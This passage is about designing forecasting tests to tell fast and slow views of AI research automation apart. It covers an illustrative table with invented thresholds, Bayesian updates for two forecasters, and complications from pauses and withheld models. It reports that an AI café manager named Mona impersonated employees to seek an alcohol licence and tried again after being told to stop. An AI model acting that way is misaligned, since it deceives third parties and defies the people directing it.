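A company could still conceal a result. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, so an employee who revealed that a model had passed the threshold might have no protection. Both sides of the joint statement want stronger whistleblower protections and regular independent audits. They also agree that people outside the companies should quickly get information about the latest capability trends, so they could ask for access together.

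### An illustrative package for 2027 and 2028

Eli and colleagues wrote at the end of the joint statement that they were working on metrics to tell their two futures apart before either arrived. Anyone drafting a test should look for those metrics first, because people on both sides would have helped choose them.

The package below is an illustration with invented thresholds and probabilities. It has one question each on research ability, the pace of progress and ordinary work.

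| Term | Research projects | Pace of progress | Small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI can do month-long AI research projects, including choosing what to try | AI progress has doubled its earlier pace | AI can manage a shop or café as well as a person can |
| Measure | Blind comparison with expert teams on 20 unpublished projects | Best model's score on a fixed version of the Epoch index | Profit over 12 months, 10 AI managers against 10 people |
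| Threshold | AI at least ties on 10 | A rise of 30 points during 2027 | AI managers' median is at least as high |
| Resolves | 31 December 2027 | 31 March 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Three researchers whom both sides choose | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | An accounting firm |
| Data source | Saved code, results and spending | Tests inside the leading companies | The businesses' accounts |
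| If the measure fails | Replace any project whose data leak | Use a second index, named in advance | Void if more than three businesses close for outside reasons |

A reader commenting on the joint statement asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60–70% of AI research tasks while people supplied the creative ideas. A test of engineering alone couldn't distinguish that world from one in which AI does everything, so the first question also includes the choice of what to try.

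For the business question, both groups of managers need the same starting conditions and rules. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again in another employee's name. Profit made through such deception shouldn't count. With ten businesses on each side, the test could detect only a large difference, and organisers would have to open the businesses by the end of 2027.

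Forecasters A and B again start by giving probabilities of 80% and 20% to the fast view, in which AI automates its own research within a few years. They agree on how likely each test result is under either view, so the result determines each forecaster's new probability.

| Question | Chance of yes, fast view | Chance of yes, slow view | A after yes / no | B after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
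| Research projects | 70% | 25% | 92% / 62% | 41% / 9% |
| Pace of progress | 50% | 10% | 95% / 69% | 56% / 12% |
| Small businesses | 50% | 20% | 91% / 71% | 38% / 14% |

If the three results are independent under each view, three yeses would move B from 20% to 90%, and three noes would move A from 80% to 36%. Mixed results would move them much less. For example, if AI matched the expert teams but progress didn't double and the AI managers did worse than people, A and B would end up almost exactly where they started.

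These results probably wouldn't be independent, so A and B should write down an update for each of the eight possible combinations of results. Real forecasters would also disagree about some of the likelihoods. For example, the AI Futures Project expects AI companies to matter more than cafés, so it might give the business result nearly the same chance under both views and hardly change its forecast.

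### The closing window

Paul Christiano said in March 2026 that strong quantitative indicators against near-term transformation were gone. A few years earlier, a sceptic could point to a time horizon of a few minutes as a sign that AI was far from doing a researcher's job. Sceptics must now rely more on what the measurements leave out, such as messy work and research judgement, and nobody has good long-running measures of those.

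Software tasks that are easy to check may soon be useless for settling this dispute. In a 2026 post, Redwood Research predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In the same post, it put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. A forecaster can therefore expect very strong results on easily checked tasks and still think full automation by the end of 2028 is unlikely.

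A deliberate slowdown could also spoil a test. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and Wiblin links to a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the pace of AI. If companies stopped their largest training runs in mid-2027, the Epoch index might rise by only 10 points that year. B shouldn't be able to claim this as evidence that automated research had stalled.

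Withheld models cause a similar problem. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues expect that companies may hold back their best models for longer if research automation gives them an advantage. Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario included a model that did nearly all of its company's AI research but refused to help the public with such research, so outsiders who tested only the public version would record a failure.

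A yes still counts if a model passes the research test during a pause or while a better model stays secret. But the agreement needs a third outcome for a no that follows a long pause or comes without access to the best models. A and B could define a long pause as three months without large training runs at any leading company, and agree that the third outcome should barely change their forecasts. They have to settle this before a pause begins, because afterwards each will know which reading of the rule helps their side.
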